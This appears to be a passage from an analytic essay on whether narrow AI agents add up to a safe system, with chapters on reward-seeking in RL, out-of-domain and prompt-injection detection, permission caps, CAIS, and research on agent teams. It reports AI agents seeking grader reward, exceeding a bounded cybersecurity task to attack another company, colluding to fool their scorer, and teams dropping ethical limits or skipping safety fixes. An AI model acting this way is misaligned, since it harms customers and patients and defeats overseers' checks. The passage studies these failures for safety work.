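More varied training would separate such goals, but it may encourage reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. A reward-seeker may be useful as long as the grader rewards what people want, but it could behave very differently where it expects a different grader or no grading.

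Intuitively, training reinforces a widely applicable habit in more situations, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also describes. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post about a toy model, works this out with equations like those for natural selection. In a simplified version, suppose a model has a 1% chance of thinking about the grader, and doing so earns it 0.3 points more than simply attempting the task. The odds of thinking about the grader then grow by a factor of e^0.3 ≈ 1.35 with each unit of training. Suppose also that after 10 units of training on any one task, the model is so good at it that thinking about the grader no longer helps.

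- With 20 units of training on one task, the odds grow only during the first 10 units, and the chance of thinking about the grader ends at 17%.
- With the same 20 units divided among four tasks, each task gets only five. The model never gets good enough at any of them for the advantage to disappear, and the chance ends at 80%.

The calculation assumes that the habit of thinking about the grader carries over completely between tasks, while skill at the tasks doesn't carry over at all. Real training lies in between. The post also shows that narrow training doesn't always prevent reward-seeking, which can win in a single environment if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves quickly. A commenter points out that arithmetic probably carries over well too, so varied training should also favour general skills that people want.

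Apollo Research checked the framework against several training pipelines and models. Other experiments have looked for reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and used invented documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried this on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Both experiments compared models with more and less training, so they don't show whether variety affects reward-seeking.

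If the prediction is right, a developer who trains a system only on refunds puts less pressure on it to seek reward. A shop that fine-tunes a general model gets less of this benefit, because the model has already had varied training at the company that made it and may keep habits from that training.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The shop could also try to detect messages outside the domain before the agent acts on them. Detection methods usually score each input for unfamiliarity and flag those above a threshold. The score may depend on the model's confidence in its answer, the input's probability under a model of ordinary inputs, or how unusual the model's internal activity is.

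Researchers often measure a detector by the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, which is 50% for guessing. In 2021 Stanislav Fort and colleagues raised the figure from 85% to 96% on a standard test in which a model has learned 100 kinds of object from small photographs and then sees photographs of ten other kinds. Detectors can still fail badly on inputs that look obviously different to people. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that some models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the animal and vehicle photographs.

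Even a good detector raises many false alarms when few inputs are outside the domain. Suppose five of the shop's 1,000 daily messages are outside it, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags about 54 messages a day, of which only four or five are outside the domain.

A change in meaning is harder to detect than a change in form, because it may affect only a few words. Suppose the detector adds up how improbable each word of a message is, on a logarithmic scale. Ordinary claims average 5 per word, and the total for a 50-word message typically varies by about 21 either way. A claim in Portuguese might add another 5 per word, or 250 in all, which is far outside the normal variation. A customer who writes that the heater has burnt her child uses mostly ordinary words. If "child" is a thousand times less likely than the word the detector would expect there, it adds only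 ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 to the total, well within the normal variation. The detector could therefore miss an emergency while flagging a claim that the shop can handle by translating it.

In 2021 Udit Arora and colleagues compared methods for detecting text that differs from a model's training data. Scores based on how improbable the text was were better at detecting a change of style or source, while scores based on the model's uncertainty were better at detecting a new topic. Both generally failed on examples that other researchers had designed to expose weaknesses in language models.

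The model may have learned the wrong features. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise the hospital where an X-ray was taken rather than signs of the disease. A detector that relied on the same features would probably flag X-rays from a new scanner and miss a new disease.

Attackers can exploit the gap between form and meaning. Großmann cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's 2026 study of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in text it reads. Classifiers meant to catch this did little better than chance when the attack worked by changing the context. For example, a fraudster might write that the manager has already approved the refund by phone, which customers ordinarily say and is sometimes true.

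### What it costs to enforce the boundary

The shop can use a specialised model instead of relying on a general one to stay in its domain. The specialised model has to be narrow in what it reads and what it can produce, like the program with 20 facts and three decisions. Making it small isn't enough. Kaczér and colleagues note that researchers have induced emergent misalignment in language models with only half a billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of the leading ones.

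That program can't read a letter, so somebody has to supply the facts. If a clerk needs two minutes per claim, 1,000 claims a day take 33 hours, so the program saves only 17 of the 50 hours that people would need to do everything. Customers could supply the facts themselves by ticking 20 boxes, but the form would have no box where the widow could explain that her husband had died.

A compromise is to let a general model read each letter and fill in the 20 facts, and let the simple program decide. Nobody sees anything else the general model might have said. It can still get a fact wrong, or follow an instruction in the letter to mark the goods as faulty. The shop also has to ignore everything in the letter that the 20 facts don't cover, including the mention of the burnt child.

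The shop can also let the general model make the decisions but limit its permissions, for instance with a shield. If the agent may approve at most 50 refunds a day, the cap limits the losses from a fault, but when 200 valid claims arrive in a day after Christmas, 150 customers will have to wait. The cap doesn't stop the agent from insulting customers or giving them dangerous advice when it explains its decisions in its own words, so the shop needs to limit free text too. It could have the agent choose from 30 approved letters, but some customers would then get an explanation that doesn't fit their case.

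Permissions work only if the agent can't get around them. METR (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents given a bounded task in a cybersecurity evaluation went far beyond it and attacked another company's systems.

Finally, the shop can have people read whatever the detector flags. At 15 minutes each, the 54 flagged messages take 13.5 hours a day and cost £270 at £20 an hour, or 27p for every claim the shop receives. This adds to the 10p for claims the agent finds unclear, but the total is still well below the £1 per claim of having people handle everything. Raising the detector's threshold would save money, but the message about the burnt child scores barely higher than an ordinary complaint, so it would probably go through unread.

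## Whether safe narrow systems add up to a safe whole

Suppose every agent in the shop stays in its domain and follows its rules. The pricing agent may set any price. The advertising agent may write "half price" about anything that cost twice as much at some time in the past month. The refund agent refuses refunds on goods that work. On Monday the pricing agent raises the price of a £40 heater to £80, and on Tuesday it lowers it back to £40. The advertising agent then announces a half-price heater, and the refund agent turns away customers who complain. No agent broke a rule, but the shop has cheated its customers. Premise 5 fails in cases like this one, so it matters how common they are and whether people can prevent them.

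### A world of bounded services

The strongest case for premise 5 comes from the engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that people could get everything they want from very powerful AI without building a single system that does everything. Drexler calls the alternative "comprehensive AI services". One service translates, another designs spacecraft, and another drives cars. If no service can handle a task, a further service develops one that can.

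A bounded service can have broad knowledge. An AI translator might contain more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any person has, because all of it helps with translation. But its task ends when it has turned one text into another, and developers can train it to work only on the current text.

Drexler thinks this arrangement makes several safety measures easier. Developers can test each service before release and then stop changing it. They can have rival services propose plans and other services look for faults in those plans. They can also keep the tools for building AI systems separate from the systems that customers use, since a translation service doesn't need to rewrite itself. He sees little demand for an agent that does everything, because customers pay for results such as a translated letter or a working spacecraft, and neither requires a system with every ability.

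He doesn't claim that such a world would automatically be safe. Connected services might start to behave like a single agent that nobody intended to build, and he asks for more research on when this would happen.

### Two replies

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo replies first that integrated agents will be more useful. He argues that many tasks don't split neatly into parts. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. He adds that if many services need the same abilities, it is probably more efficient to build one system that has them all and picks up new tasks quickly.

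His second reply is that goals can arise when services are combined. Something has to choose and direct the services for each new task, which takes a broad understanding of the world and long-term planning. If this overseer pursues goals of its own, it can use all the other services to achieve them. Companies will also want to remove people who slow the work down. Once a chief executive can't improve on the AI's advice, the company may let the AI decide and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

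The AI agents of 2026 partly bear out both Drexler, who expected the work to be divided among many systems, and Ngo, who expected each system to have broad abilities. Drexler (2026) writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that systems with many components have become dominant, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as a collection of interacting services. But the components often aren't narrow. The dozens of agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem all ran Claude, a general model. Developers can switch the same model between managing, programming and research by changing its instructions.

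Some evidence also suggests that groups of agents can take up projects that nobody gave them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes what investigators found after the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes, yet they worked together for days on ways to fool the program that scored them. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack as outside its intended scope and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". These agents all had similar tasks, so they could gain from the same trick. Fifty services with different jobs would have less reason to work together.

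### When guarantees compose

Engineers can sometimes prove that a system is safe by proving properties of its parts. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove that each part does what it should as long as certain assumptions hold, then show that the other parts satisfy those assumptions.

Suppose the shop wants to pay out at most £3,000 a day in refunds, using two components.

| Component | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
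|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | It sends at most 30 payment orders a day and never uses an order number twice | The payment service confirms each order before the next one |
| Payment service | It pays each order once, pays at most £100, and confirms it | No two orders have the same number |

Each component depends on the other, so the proof starts with the first order, which must have a new number because there are no earlier orders. The payment service therefore pays it once and confirms it. The refund agent now has a correct count and gives the second order a new number, and the same reasoning covers every later order. The shop therefore pays at most 30 × £100 = £3,000. It can also replace either component with another that offers the same guarantee on the same assumptions, without rechecking the rest of the system.

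Without a first step, the reasoning is circular. Suppose two agents handle receipts, and each passes on only valid receipts, assuming the other has checked them. Both of these statements can be true even though neither agent checks any receipts.

A new component can also invalidate an old proof. If a marketing agent starts sending gift payments through the same service and numbers its own orders from 1, two orders will soon have the same number. The guarantee then no longer holds, even though nobody has changed the refund agent or the payment service.

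### Two harmless errors that do harm together

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) proves that safety certificates can fail to combine even within a single record. The paper studies agents that look up a record and then act on it. The record may have the wrong category, and its numbers may be slightly off. A developer could certify that an action stays safe despite a wrong category, and separately that it stays safe despite a wrong number.

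Suppose the shop's refund limit is £100. The recorded amount may be up to £5 too low. The record may also list the goods under the wrong category, in which case the correct limit is £90. The agent wants to approve a refund of £88.

| Error | Highest true amount | True limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £88 | £100 | Yes |
| Amount only | £93 | £100 | Yes |
| Category only | £88 | £90 | Yes |
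| Both | £93 | £90 | No |

In general, let q be the limit, ε the largest error in the amount and Δ the drop in the limit. A refund x passes both separate checks but can fail when the errors occur together if

q − Δ − ε < x ≤ min(q − ε, q − Δ).

For the shop, this means refunds above £85 and up to £90. The range is as wide as the smaller of the two errors, which is £5 here.

Assume-guarantee reasoning explains the failure. The certificate for the amount assumes that the category is right, and vice versa, but nobody has shown that either assumption holds.

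The remedy is to check the errors together. Delattre and colleagues list every category the record might really belong to, test the whole range of amounts for each, and allow the action only if all the tests pass. Allowing for one category error, each of their records had 8 to 18 categories to test, which takes very little computation. With this check, the shop would send refunds between £85 and £90 to a person. The theorem rules out checking each error separately, but checking them together is still practical when the errors are in two fields of one record, though it gets harder when the parts are whole services.

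### Counting the interactions

Fifty domains form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. An engineer who examined one pair each working day would need almost five years. The trick with the heater took three agents, and examining all 19,600 groups of three would take another 78 years. There are about 10^15 groups of two or more.

Most of these groups may not matter. Drexler points out that people can learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations separately because these subjects depend little on each other. Someone who runs a chemical plant must coordinate all four but needs only a limited part of what each specialist knows.

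If each of the 50 domains deals directly with at most four others, there are at most 100 interfaces to examine. Engineers can write down what each side of an interface assumes and guarantees, then use assume-guarantee reasoning to cover the larger groups as well. Small treewidth reduces the work in satisfiability problems in a similar way. If each domain has 1,000 possible states, the 50 domains together have 10^150 combinations. But if the connections form a tree, there are only 49 of them, and each requires checking 1,000 × 1,000 combinations, or 49 million in all.

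This works only if the domains affect each other solely through the interfaces. Real domains share customers, money and staff. The pricing and advertising agents may never exchange a message, but the same people see the price and the advertisement. Services that run on one general model also share its faults, so a single fault could appear in all 50 at once.

A connection can be easy to deal with once someone notices it. The shop could forbid "half price" claims unless the higher price had lasted 28 days. But the engineer who wrote the pricing rules had no particular reason to think about advertising.

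### Teams of aligned agents

Großmann's claim that alignment doesn't compose applies both to groups of AI systems and to their interactions with the rest of society. For example, a thousand agents might each file a proper application and together overwhelm an office that relied on the effort of applying to limit how many people applied.

Großmann cites several experiments on groups. In one, by De Marzo and colleagues, agents had their own default opinions, but pressure to conform could push the whole population towards the opposite view. In another, Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents interacted could substantially change what the group decided. Großmann accepts that none of the studies he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned at the start.

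He is right that alignment doesn't carry over by default, but guarantees can carry over. They did in the payment example above because the shop could write down exactly what each component had to do for the other.

The most detailed study he cites is Shen, Zhu and colleagues' *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). The researchers gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to teams of agents running the same model. In ten tasks, the agents wrote a consulting proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. For example, one client is a regional bank that wants to grow and raise its profits, which Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software that recommends news articles and software that decides which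 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Another AI model scored the proposals from 1 to 7 on how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams, while teams did better on business goals. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, whereas in teams, agents willing to help stopped emailing those that refused. With refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical, scoring it 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

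Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why. Managers split each job into small tasks, and ethical limits they hadn't written into a task tended to disappear. Agents with a broad role raised concerns, but those that only searched the web or projected revenue didn't. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work.

The gap depends a lot on the model and the task. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

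| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The researchers found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, though one of these could hardly follow the instructions for sending emails.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models had closed the gap, using the two software tasks and teams of one manager and eight programmers. In the sepsis task, the software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 while discharging everyone else at $500 already costs $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

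With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other recent models and about one point for a weaker one. In the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability, or even from how a team of the same model did on another task.

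Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data. When they saw that it would miss patients, they were less likely to fix it, since the fault often lay outside their own part. The gap averaged 24 points across the five models, and fell to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the whole system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

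Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task and mostly did so on the news task, where one model still fell 8 points short.

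This counts against premise 5 as it stands, because eight programmers can each finish their part properly and still produce software that misses most of the patients it should catch. But the missing requirement, "catch 95% of sepsis cases", was quite narrow, and specifying it clearly doesn't require a theory of human values. It didn't belong to any one part, so somebody had to be responsible for it.

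### Whether human institutions show the way

Drexler answers such worries by arguing that people already carry out large projects safely by dividing the work into bounded roles. In a well-run project, some teams propose plans, decision-makers choose among them, other teams carry out limited tasks on limited budgets, and monitors report problems. Spacecraft reach the Moon this way even though nobody understands the whole project. He thinks AI systems could fill most of these roles while people make the main choices. Rival planners and critics would make it hard for the systems to conspire, so no single system would have to be reliable.

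Unlike assume-guarantee reasoning, which requires every part to meet its guarantee, this approach relies on the parts failing at different times. If two critics each miss 10% of bad plans, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both. If they run on the same model and miss the same plans, the second critic adds nothing. The experiments above show that adding reviewers isn't enough, but they don't test the varied critics that Drexler has in mind, because all the agents within each team ran on one model.

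Human institutions have the same weakness. Srinivasan and colleagues compare their results to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and to experiments in which each bystander to an emergency left it to the others to respond. People have had a long time to develop remedies such as safety officers, and it is encouraging that a similar remedy worked on AI agents.

The comparison is also less encouraging because people bring general values to narrow jobs. A refunds clerk who reads that a heater has burnt a child will tell someone, even if neither her job description nor the usual norms of her role mention burns. Institutions depend on this more than their rules suggest. A program that reads 20 facts can't do this. A general model might, but the programmers in the sepsis teams often did nothing about a danger because it wasn't part of their task.

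### What bounded roles leave over

The system also has to choose a service for each case. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as points in a space, with similar ones close together, and sending each task to the nearest service. The letter about the burnt child would probably go to refunds, because most of it is about returning a heater. To send it elsewhere, the system has to recognise that the child's injury matters more than the price of the heater, which is a judgement about values.

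Someone or something also has to resolve conflicts between domains. A hospital can settle some of them in advance, for instance by deciding how much it will spend to avoid one missed case of sepsis and writing that number into a specification. But 50 domains will produce conflicts that nobody has foreseen, and adding objectives to try to cover them all makes agreement harder to reach.

People can judge these conflicts if there aren't too many. Suppose each of the 50 domains handles 1,000 cases a day, and one case in 1,000 involves a conflict with another domain. That makes 50 conflicts a day. At 15 minutes each, they take 12.5 hours, which is enough work for two people. The AI systems then don't need general values of their own, but they do have to recognise conflicts. This works only as long as the company keeps those two people, and Ngo's point about the chief executive applies to them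 as well.

Finally, people have to decide which services should exist. Drexler expects AI to become very good at pleasing people while harming them, as games designed to be addictive already do. A service that designs such games could meet its specification, pass every test and have no harmful interactions with the other 49. Anyone who objects to it has to say that the game is bad for the people who enjoy it, and those people may well disagree.
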